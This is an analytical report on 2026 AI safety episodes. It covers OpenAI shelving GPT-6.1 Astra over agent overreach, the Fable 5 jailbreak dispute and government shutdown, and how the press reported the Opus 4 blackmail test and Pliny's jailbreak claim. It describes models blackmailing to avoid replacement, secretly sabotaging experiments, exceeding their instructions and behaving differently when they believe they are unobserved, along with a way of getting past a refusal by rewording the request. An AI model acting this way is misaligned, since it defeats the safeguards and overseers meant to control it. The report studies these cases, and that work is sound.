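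OpenAI also lost fairly little by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and OpenAI expected its next models to be more capable anyway. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and by November 17 Epoch AI had found it roughly level with Claude Fable 5.2, the top scorer on Epoch's index of general ability (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Customers therefore got an upgrade in November instead of October. OpenAI would have lost much more by withholding GPT-6 Astra, because that model was its big advance over Sol.

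These findings don't fully distinguish the two cases. The replayed tasks and AISI's test showed that GPT-6 Astra had the same faults as GPT-6.1 Astra at a lower rate, and OpenAI released it with monitoring. OpenAI had to decide how much of this behaviour was acceptable, and Jain's remark about laziness suggests that the decision took judgement. A model that asks permission at every step is safe but nearly useless. GPT-6.1 Astra had reportedly become less lazy, and its overreach may have been a side effect of that improvement.

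In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI a fair bit of credit but objects that a private company should not make such decisions. Secrecy strengthens his objection, because outsiders could use AISI's results to examine and dispute the reasons for releasing Astra, but they have to take the reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 on trust. That is easier to accept when a company errs towards caution, but with the same lack of evidence, outsiders could not tell if a company had released a model that barely met the standard for release.

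### Unreleased models still in use

Shelving a model protects the public from its release but not from its use inside the company. Companies use their models for coding and research long before customers get them, and the Hugging Face attack began with agents in an internal test. Ray quotes Jain as saying that OpenAI wants its models to be safe during internal work as well as after release. In her published remarks, Jain does not say whether staff kept using GPT-6.1 Astra after September.

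OpenAI has tightened its internal rules. New Astra models must now pass behaviour tests and then spend an initial period in restricted use before employees can use them widely as coding agents. OpenAI says it aims to have its monitoring system raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. The company said the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

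The replayed tasks give a rough idea of why this is worthwhile. Astra had 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600. At that rate, a single employee would rarely encounter serious overreach, but a large company using the model all day could encounter it quite regularly. OpenAI considers these results a better guide to risk in its own internal use than in use outside the company.

In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. It reported that these models were far more powerful than the companies' public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. The report is evidence of alarm among people who know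 the systems, but Axios gave no figure for "many", and the test results behind the employees' fears are not public.

OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. It had written that month in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that stricter requirements were already slowing them. According to Axios, employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic answered that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and that Anthropic itself might slow down or hold back.

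Limiting a model to internal use would remove the danger of misuse by strangers, which was the main reason for Astra's cyber restrictions. It would do much less to stop a model from exceeding its instructions, as the incidents with early versions of Mythos Preview inside Anthropic showed. A company could also use its strongest model every day without ever releasing it, publishing a system card or giving the government a preview, and outsiders might learn of the model's failures only from an interview or a leak.

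## Claude Fable 5: suspended after a reported jailbreak

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with added safeguards from the class it had withheld from the public in April. Amazon researchers then reported a way around its cyber safeguards. On June 12, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic shut the model down worldwide. Before Fable 5 returned on July 1, the two sides disagreed more about whether the researchers' result was a jailbreak than about what they had got the model to do.

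### What testers found before the release

Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave to selected Glasswing partners with the cyber safeguards lifted. In Fable 5, classifiers check each request, and the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers the ones they block. The safety of the public release therefore depended mainly on how hard it was to get past the classifiers.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* reported that red-teaming of these safeguards had taken "thousands of hours in total" and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. CNAS, citing the system card, reported that AISI had developed a jailbreak within hours and extended it within days. The card, which Anthropic published at launch, supports both accounts, but both are incomplete.

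AISI attacked the final version of the safeguards. Within a few hours, it had a jailbreak that worked on single questions about topics such as finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, the attack sometimes got the model through several steps of a malicious task using software tools. AISI could not reliably get the model to complete a long task, a limit that CNAS does not mention.

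Anthropic did not mention AISI's result in its June 12 statement. It had been more careful in its launch post three days earlier, writing that outside red-teamers had found no universal jailbreak "on long-form agentic tasks so far" and that AISI had made progress towards one. A footnote to that post (Anthropic, 2026) defines a universal jailbreak as one that lets a user work with the model "as if its safeguards were not present". AISI had not achieved that, but its single-question attack may well have been universal in CNAS's looser sense of working on many different requests. The card does not give the share of questions on which the attack worked.

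| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Jailbreak for single questions, partial success on longer tasks |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one simple task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one attack, about five seeking a universal one | One browser exploit and some simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
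| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No jailbreak |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | No harmful answers to single cyber questions |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of short tasks completed, against 57% for Opus 4.8 |

The public bounty accounted for the largest share of testing hours in the card, but its participants attacked a stand-in for Fable 5 and could not fully automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block. AISI's result deserves more weight because AISI attacked the real safeguards, using both experts and automated methods.

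Anthropic wrote that it expected the classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack" by top experts. They arguably fell short of that for single questions. AISI cautioned that it had limited time and had to adapt its methods, so its times are of little use for comparing Fable 5 with other models, such as GPT-5.5 (six hours). AISI was still testing when Anthropic released the model.

No threshold in Anthropic's policies required the company to wait. It had placed the model in the lower of two cyber risk tiers in its legal compliance framework, and it added the new classifiers voluntarily. To release the model quickly, it set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic calls this extra blocking the safety margin, and made the margin much larger than for any earlier model.

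At launch, the safeguards together intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but they had a large effect on some subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56% when refusals counted as failures. For biology, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

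### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive tells the Treasury Secretary about the finding |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department issues its order, and Anthropic takes both models offline |
| June 14 | Anthropic's technical staff reach Washington, and security experts publish an open letter |
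| June 16 | The talks have ended without agreement |
| June 26 | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
| June 30 | The government lifts the export controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Soon after launch, Anthropic had already disputed a jailbreak claim separate from Amazon's report, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, write that Amazon promptly told Anthropic what its researchers had found. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, then mentioned the findings to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that the cyber abilities of all the leading models worried him. Executives of other technology companies also raised concerns about Fable 5, according to The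 Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*.

Anthropic and the White House disagree about how much warning Anthropic got. The flyingpenguin blog post *Amazon Told the White House to Kill Anthropic Fable Model* collects both accounts. Anthropic says officials called at 1:30 p.m. on June 12, gave it 90 minutes to take the models down and did not explain the threat. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., nearly four hours after the call, so the 90-minute deadline and the hours of discussion could both have happened. Anthropic probably could not have fixed the model in that time, since it took more than two weeks to bring it back with a fix.

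The order required Anthropic to get government approval before giving any foreign national access to either model. US export rules treat access by a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that the government's order also shut out AISI. AISI's team had come closest to a universal jailbreak and had not finished its tests.

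Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers not designed for publicly accessible AI systems. Four members of the House of Representatives asked the Commerce Department what technical evaluations supported the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). They also asked whether other public models had the same ability, and whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem.

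### What the Amazon researchers found

Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and has given the fullest public description of it. In the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it, and the researchers took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so asking for fixes could reveal the flaws Fable 5 had refused to look for.

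Anthropic's account became slightly more serious over time. On June 12, the company described a small number of minor, known flaws. On June 30, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that in one case the model had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. This code may be one of the scripts Moussouris described, since testing a fix often requires attempting the attack. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, explained in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that such a demonstration helps defenders understand a flaw but can also give attackers a blueprint.

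Anthropic then tested whether other models could do the same. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, among others, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anyone with the report could repeat this comparison, and it is good evidence that an attacker could get everything the Amazon researchers got from Fable 5 by using other models.

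The comparison is less informative about what else the technique might have unlocked, because finding flaws that every model can find doesn't show whether the technique would also draw out the skills that set a Mythos-class model apart. One of those skills is writing exploits. In Anthropic's tests without safeguards, Mythos 5 wrote a working exploit for Firefox in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs on another exploit-writing test, but nobody in those runs was trying to evade them.

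Mowshowitz proposed an experiment that would show whether the Amazon technique provides a real capability gain. Testers would take real, unpatched code containing a flaw that Mythos could find and exploit but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Without knowing where the flaw was, some would attack the code through Fable 5 with the technique, and others would use the weaker models. The gain would be real if the Fable 5 group did better. Anthropic's published comparison covers only the flaws described in the Amazon report.

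### What each side wanted

David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's version on June 13. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that a trusted partner had bypassed the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. He said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. New Kerala (2026) quotes Sacks as saying it was "difficult to fathom" how Anthropic could call such a jailbreak of a "cyber weapon" anything but serious. Sacks said his account was what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so he may not have witnessed the exchange with Amodei.

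The administration had other grievances against Anthropic. They were in a legal fight over military use of the company's models, and Sacks had earlier accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to win favourable regulation. He denied that these disputes influenced the order. But Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos users that officials had already approved, and officials suspected one of them of links to China. Tom's Hardware relays another press account, which says that suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos also influenced the White House. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. The Amazon finding may therefore have given the government an occasion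 to do what parts of it already wanted.

Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It wrote that applying that standard to every company "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had just filed to sell shares to the public, so it had a strong commercial reason to play the finding down. Still, AISI's results support its broader point, because AISI researchers had jailbroken every model they had tried by December 2025.

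Amazon's motives are less clear. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplied much of its computing power, so it stood to lose from the shutdown. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) raised the question of why a major investor would do Anthropic such harm. Amazon said only that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it does not share those discussions. Jassy may not have expected his warning to lead to export controls.

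Moussouris argued that the Amazon requests worked because they were defensive, and that the result was "not a guardrail bypass". She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). However, her company sells help with managing software flaws, and she sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, whose order she was criticising. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that an official told Axios the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat". Her politics may explain why the White House did not trust her review, but they do not affect whether she described the report correctly.

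Stamos organised the open letter. SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports that it was addressed to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the National Cyber Director. About 100 security professionals had signed it by June 15. Many of them work for companies that need good tools for finding flaws, and Stamos is an executive at Corridor, a security start-up. Moussouris said that her colleagues who signed had not read the Amazon report.

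The signers argued that the technique allowed only a secure code review that other models could also perform, and Anthropic's comparison supports this. They also wrote that Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. This second claim is harder to reconcile with the Firefox results, at least for exploits, and a government that believed Anthropic's earlier warnings about Mythos had reason to doubt it.

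### Whether it was a jailbreak

Much of the argument depends on what the classifiers were supposed to block. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list that sorts cyber requests into four groups.

| Group | Example | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk, with legitimate uses | Writing exploits, or finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block |
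| Low-risk, with legitimate uses | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Fixing simple or known flaws | Allow |

By this list, the request to review the code was low-risk, so the classifiers had been overcautious about it, and the request to fix the code was mostly benign. The company therefore concedes that the researchers bypassed a safeguard but puts the bypass in its least serious category, because they reached only an answer within the safety margin that Anthropic blocked as a precaution. Moussouris goes further and argues that there was nothing to bypass, because the model did what a defender should want.

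The administration was concerned that the safeguard could be bypassed. Fable 5 had refused a request, but the researchers got much the same result by asking differently. A safeguard has failed if people can get what it is meant to withhold, whether or not that thing is dangerous. Officials also knew that the same classifiers restricted access to the full abilities of Mythos, so an easy way past a mild restriction could suggest to them that the stricter ones were weak too.

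Anthropic's documents gave officials some grounds for that reading. The four-part list did not come out until July. The system card officials could read in June described the blocks as covering activities with both offensive and defensive uses, and directed customers to Opus 4.8 for those activities. Someone relying on the card would have expected Fable 5 not to help find flaws in code, however the user phrased the request.

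This was a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, because a change of prompt got past a safeguard. Based on the public evidence, it was narrow and gave little or no capability gain, so a worldwide shutdown looks disproportionate. The government could have strengthened its case by publishing evidence that the technique produced a larger gain. Anthropic says the order gave no specific details of the security concern.

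Anthropic has since worked with Amazon and others on a severity scale for jailbreaks, and it changed its own claims to match. The system card for Fable 5.1, the next version, reports that Anthropic found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. This differs from claiming "no universal jailbreak", because a technique could work on many kinds of requests without being rated critical.

### The repair and the return

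Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in the Amazon report. The classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The company gives no figure for variations on the technique, which a blocked attacker would presumably try.

When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. In Anthropic's comparison, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that had found the same flaws. The repair restored Fable 5's safeguard, but if the comparison is right, attackers can still do nearly everything they could before.

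Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more innocent requests during routine coding and debugging, but does not say how many more. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defence. The 99% figure suggests she was too pessimistic about blocking the technique, but the extra false alarms support her second prediction. She had not changed her mind by July, when she titled a post "Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders".

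CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Experts in the department that issued the order therefore apparently thought well of the safeguards Fable 5 had at the time. However, this is Anthropic's paraphrase, and it includes no test results or definition of "strong".

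On June 26 the government let a set of US organisations resume using Mythos 5, the less guarded of the two models, but the public did not regain access to Fable 5 until July 1. At that stage, officials were evidently more willing to rely on vetting users than on classifiers.

Along with the model's return, Anthropic announced four commitments to the US government:

- For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give officials expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign staff to help them test both.
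- It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks, notify the relevant officials and share new safeguards for independent testing.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government tests.
- It will work with the government and other companies towards a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Some of this extends Anthropic's existing work with CAISI and other agencies. The second commitment is the most relevant to what went wrong in June, when an investor's chief executive took the finding to the Treasury before Anthropic and the government had agreed on what it meant. Under the new arrangement, officials should hear about such a finding from Anthropic, together with the company's assessment and any fix.

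The commitments bind only Anthropic. They do not settle how serious a jailbreak must be before the government can order a model offline, or how long a company has to fix it first. Anthropic asked for regulation that applies equally to all leading developers, with a "durable, transparent process" for government involvement in releases. Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026) argued that the order had done damage that lifting it could not undo.

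## How test findings change between the report and the news story

Most people who followed the Fable 5 dispute learned about Amazon's finding from the news, and few if any of the reporters had read Amazon's report. Reporters had more to work from on the blackmail test of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because Anthropic had published its own account. When the jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed in June 2026 to have broken Fable 5, reporters had some screenshots and a denial. In all three cases, the news stories left out some of the same details: the test conditions, the results of other models, the version tested, the number of attempts, and the interests of whoever was speaking.

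### The blackmail test

Anthropic described the set-up in a few sentences of its system card for Claude Opus 4. Testers asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. In its standing instructions, the testers told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. They also designed the scenario so that the model could only accept its replacement or blackmail the engineer.

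Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs, even when the emails said the new system was more capable and shared its values. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the new system had different values, but Anthropic did not report that rate or the number of runs. Earlier models blackmailed less often. When Opus 4 had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

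In its summary of findings, four pages before the 84% figure, Anthropic called such extreme actions "rare and difficult to elicit" in the final model. Both statements can be true, because testers rarely saw this behaviour across everything they tried but saw it most of the time in a scenario designed to produce it. A news story that quoted both without this explanation would seem to contradict itself.

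Anthropic released Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, the first model to get the company's ASL-3 protections, the third of four levels in its policy at the time. Anthropic chose that level because it could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it said the new limits on use were "narrowly focused" on such weapons. The blackmail test did not determine the terms of release, and the company did not think the misbehaviour in its alignment tests amounted to "a major new risk".

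### From the system card to the headlines

The BBC's headline, *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*, did not mention that this happened in a test. Nolan (2025) called the test "fictional and highly contrived", but her headline, *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*, presented the threat as a real event. Fox Business opened *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it* by saying that the model "isn't afraid to use" blackmail. The Daily Caller News Foundation called the 84% an "aggression rate", which makes a forced choice between two options sound like a general trait.

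The articles were mostly more complete than their headlines, which editors often write. The BBC explained the fictional company, the two options and the model's preference for ethical means. PC Gamer reported the instruction about long-term consequences and that 84% was not the highest rate.

PC Gamer's headline did not distinguish between the versions of Claude used in different tests. It put the 84% figure next to Apollo Research's finding that Claude engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model. Apollo had tested an early version with severe problems, including a readiness to obey harmful instructions, and advised against deploying it, even inside Anthropic. Anthropic later largely fixed the obedience problem, which it thought explained most of Apollo's results.

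Nolan and Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) both said that Apollo had examined an early version. Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model, and based its reassurance on similar scenarios in its own automated audit. Neither story mentioned that these results were missing. This made Anthropic look better, so not every omission in the coverage made the finding more alarming.

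Axios also separated the ASL-3 decision, which it attributed largely to weapons, from the "other troubling behaviors". The BBC did not mention ASL-3, so its readers could not tell which result had affected the release. At least one outlet put the weapons finding first. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, TIME published an article about that finding before Anthropic announced the model, then temporarily took it down.

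### Other companies' models, and later ones

The BBC also quoted a social media post by Aengus Lynch, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who wrote that "we see blackmail across all frontier models", whatever goals the models had. Nobody outside Anthropic could check this in May. A month later, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* reported blackmail tests on 16 models from several developers. The testers had repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave, then gave the same prompts to the other models. The table shows how often some of the models chose blackmail, with each rate based on 100 runs.

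| Model | Facing replacement, with a goal that conflicted with the company's | Facing replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

No model blackmailed anyone when it faced neither a threat nor a goal conflict. Lynch was right that Claude was not the only model to resort to blackmail, and a small addition to the prompt raised even Llama 4 Maverick's rate to 12%. But he was wrong that goals made no difference, since GPT-4.1 resorted to blackmail in 80 of 100 runs when it had a conflicting goal and in none when it did not.

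Anthropic opened its post with a chart of five popular models, all with rates of 79% or more, and put the chart of all 16 models much further down. Fortune (2025) mistakenly reported DeepSeek-R1's 79% as the lowest rate, when it was the lowest only among the five models in the first chart.

One experiment in the same study makes it harder to dismiss the finding on the grounds that the scenario was staged. Anthropic told Opus 4 to work out first whether it was in a test or in real use. The model resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in a test. Anthropic cautioned that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour. The company also knew of no such case in real use, which is important for any story about these results.

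Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on this evaluation. This is progress, but a perfect score on a famous test may not carry over to other situations. Training on similar invented scenarios brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, yet the model still misbehaved much more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models did. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits cannot yet rule out that Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

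The Jerusalem Post reported the improvement well in May 2026. It wrote that newer models had stopped blackmailing "during testing" and that Anthropic still treated the problem as unsolved. Without those two qualifications, the story would have been as misleading as reports of the blackmail were a year earlier.

In more recent tests, reported in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put models from six developers into staged situations, with 20 runs per model. In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment and secretly sabotaged it in 11 runs. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 did something similar in one run, and ten other models never did. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking the models by how deceptive they are, though such a ranking would make an obvious headline. Twenty runs are enough to show that a behaviour recurs but too few to rank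 models by how often they do it, and the researchers had adjusted the scenario to a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### The Amazon report

Katie Moussouris, who reviewed Amazon's report on Fable 5 for Anthropic, wrote in her Luta Security post that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. News stories therefore relied heavily on her, Anthropic and unnamed sources. Early accounts included the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, Kahn's article in Fortune and an Atlantic article that Willison (2026) quoted.

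| Account | Sources for the finding | How it described the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Examiner, June 13 | The Wall Street Journal for Amazon's role, an interview with Moussouris, Anthropic's statement | A jailbreak |
| ITPro | Anthropic's statement, with Amazon's part described as "reportedly" | A potential narrow jailbreak, in Anthropic's words |
| Kahn, June 15 | Moussouris's post | Both a jailbreak and "fix this code" |
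| The Atlantic, by June 16 | An interview with Moussouris | A jailbreak, though she called it the model "working as intended" |

Moussouris's wording changed within two days. On June 13, she told the Washington Examiner that the researchers "were trying to bypass the Fable guardrails". She added that testers could turn the resulting scripts into proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates that an attack works. By June 15, she had written in her post that the scripts tested the patches and that the result was "not a guardrail bypass". These accounts are compatible, since researchers can try to bypass a safeguard and get something harmless, and testing a patch may require attempting the attack. But the work sounds like offence in the first account and defence in the second. On June 30, Anthropic acknowledged that the model had produced exploit code in one case, which was closer to her first account.

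Most of Kahn's readers would have got the second version. The headline blamed "three little words", and his first sentence described "a simple technique" consisting of those words. He did explain further down that the researchers had needed a manual process to produce the scripts, and that an attacker could use the same approach to spot flaws. He also wrote that Moussouris had found the jailbreak simple, although she denied in her post that there had been any bypass.

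The two labels led readers to different conclusions. "Jailbreak" suggests that someone broke a defence and got something dangerous, but it leaves out Anthropic's evidence that other models could find the same flaws. "Fix this code" suggests an innocent request that officials misunderstood, and leaves out the manual steps and Fable 5's refusal, just beforehand, to review the same code. A fair short description would need to include both that the researchers got round a refusal and that what they obtained was available elsewhere.

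Some paraphrases changed the meaning. ITPro reported that Anthropic believed the jailbreak method was widely available in other models. But in the statement that the Washington Examiner quoted, Anthropic said that other public models could find the flaws "without requiring a bypass". The Atlantic called the document "the White House's report" in a sentence that didn't mention its author, a major investor in Anthropic. Willison repeated that description, then linked to Moussouris's post the same day and wrote that he "should have gone straight to the source".

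CyberScoop reported that Anthropic had red-teamed Fable 5 for 1,000 hours. The public bug bounty, which took about that long, was on Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's June 12 statement put the total at "thousands of hours". CyberScoop probably applied the bounty's figure to the wrong model.

Much of what readers learned about the government's motives came from unnamed people. Kahn repeated a suggestion from Axios that Anthropic's choice of Moussouris as a reviewer had increased tensions and perhaps led to the export controls. He first attributed this to a source familiar with the administration's thinking, then called the same person "the official". Someone who knows what officials think is not necessarily an official, and Kahn was relaying a conversation that Axios had with that person. Coverage of Moussouris's own interests was also uneven. Kahn mentioned her government advisory roles but not that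 her company sells help with managing software flaws, while The Atlantic reported her statement that Anthropic was not paying her.

Anthropic's first description was the one that spread. The Washington Examiner quoted the company's June 12 account of a few minor, known flaws. Anthropic did not disclose the exploit code until 18 days later, so the story could not have mentioned it.

### Pliny's claim

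Shortly after Fable 5 came out on June 9, Pliny posted on X that the model was "liberated". According to SecurityWeek, Pliny claimed to have got useful answers on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. The evidence was several screenshots and a text that was supposedly the model's system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model.

Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak. It said Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after a refusal, which works on nearly all language models, but had not bypassed the separate classifiers that guard against the worst misuse. According to Anthropic, some of the answers had not come from Fable 5, and the others contained only general, public information. The company also said it had reviewed recent use of the model and found no evidence that anyone had got genuinely dangerous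 material past the safeguards.

Part of the disagreement was about what counts as a jailbreak. In the ordinary sense, it is any way of getting a model to do something it was trained to refuse. Anthropic used the word only for techniques that defeat its core protections and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Pliny could easily have got past a refusal without meeting Anthropic's definition.

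The point that some answers came from the wrong model deserved more attention. SecurityWeek does not identify that model, but Opus 4.8 is a plausible candidate because it takes over whenever Fable 5's classifiers block a request. If Opus 4.8 wrote those answers, the screenshots of them would be evidence that the classifiers had worked. To judge the claim, outsiders would need to know which model wrote each answer, how many attempts had failed, and whether the answers contained anything that a web search would not turn up. Anthropic could see its own usage records, but it was also defending a product it had launched that week.

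SecurityWeek gave both sides and put the dispute in its headline. So did VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, which drew on SecurityWeek and noted that nobody had confirmed the system prompt was authentic. But VPNCentral then presented the government's order as the next stage of the same controversy. The order followed a separate finding reported by Amazon, so a reader could have wrongly concluded that Pliny had got the model shut down.

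Other accounts reported the claim as fact. HEAL Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Jailbroken to Generate Stack Exploits* opened by stating that Pliny "defeats Claude Fable 5's safety classifiers", which Anthropic disputed. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, the security expert Schneier (2026) wrote that someone had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks within days. His two-sentence post, published on June 23, did not mention Anthropic's denial, which SecurityWeek had printed more than a week earlier.

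Some of Schneier's readers added useful context. One linked to Pliny's original announcement. Another asked what the result meant, given that Pliny had apparently needed many tricks and rare experience, and concluded "not much". That may be too dismissive, because a skilled person can publish a technique for others to copy. But the reader was asking about effort and capability gain, which the post had left out.

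### What reporters add

Reporters also brought out facts that the companies had not published. The public learned why OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra largely from an interview in the Wall Street Journal. The Journal also identified Amazon as the source of the Fable 5 finding, though Amazon would not confirm this. Moussouris first described the report in an interview with the Washington Examiner, and that description might never have become public otherwise. Anthropic's executives acknowledged Opus 4's behaviour on the record when Axios pressed them about it at the company's developer conference, and they agreed that it needed further study.

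Companies also choose which details to report. Anthropic published the 84% figure without the number of runs, so reporters could not have found that number in the system card. Much of the coverage's language describing models as if they were people also came from the company. *Agentic Misalignment* describes models that "independently and intentionally choose harmful actions", wording that is only slightly more restrained, if at all, than that of Fox Business.

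*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) examines whether such wording changes public views of AI, and reproduces passages from Anthropic's blackmail study. It does not measure how accurately the press reports AI research, and three prominent cases cannot show how often stories go wrong. A study of press accuracy would need a large sample of system cards and the news stories about them, with people coding each story for the details it kept, added or lost.

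### Checks a reader can apply

*New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You* (Shibu, 2025), published in Entrepreneur, is a fairly typical story about the Opus 4 test. The table compares it with the system card on six questions.

| Question | In Shibu's story | In the system card |
|---|---|---|
| What did the testers set up? | A fictional company, and a choice between blackmail and shutdown | The same, plus an instruction to consider long-term consequences for the model's goals |
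| How did other models do? | Opus 4 had a "much higher" rate than earlier models, with no figure for them | Earlier models did it less often, also with no figure |
| Which version did they test? | Claude Opus 4, with no version specified | The final model, the default for results in the card |
| How many attempts were there? | Not given | Not given |
| Who is speaking, and what is their interest? | Anthropic and one of its researchers | Anthropic, reporting on its own product |
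| What did the company do about it? | Not given | Released the model with stronger protections, but because of weapons risks |

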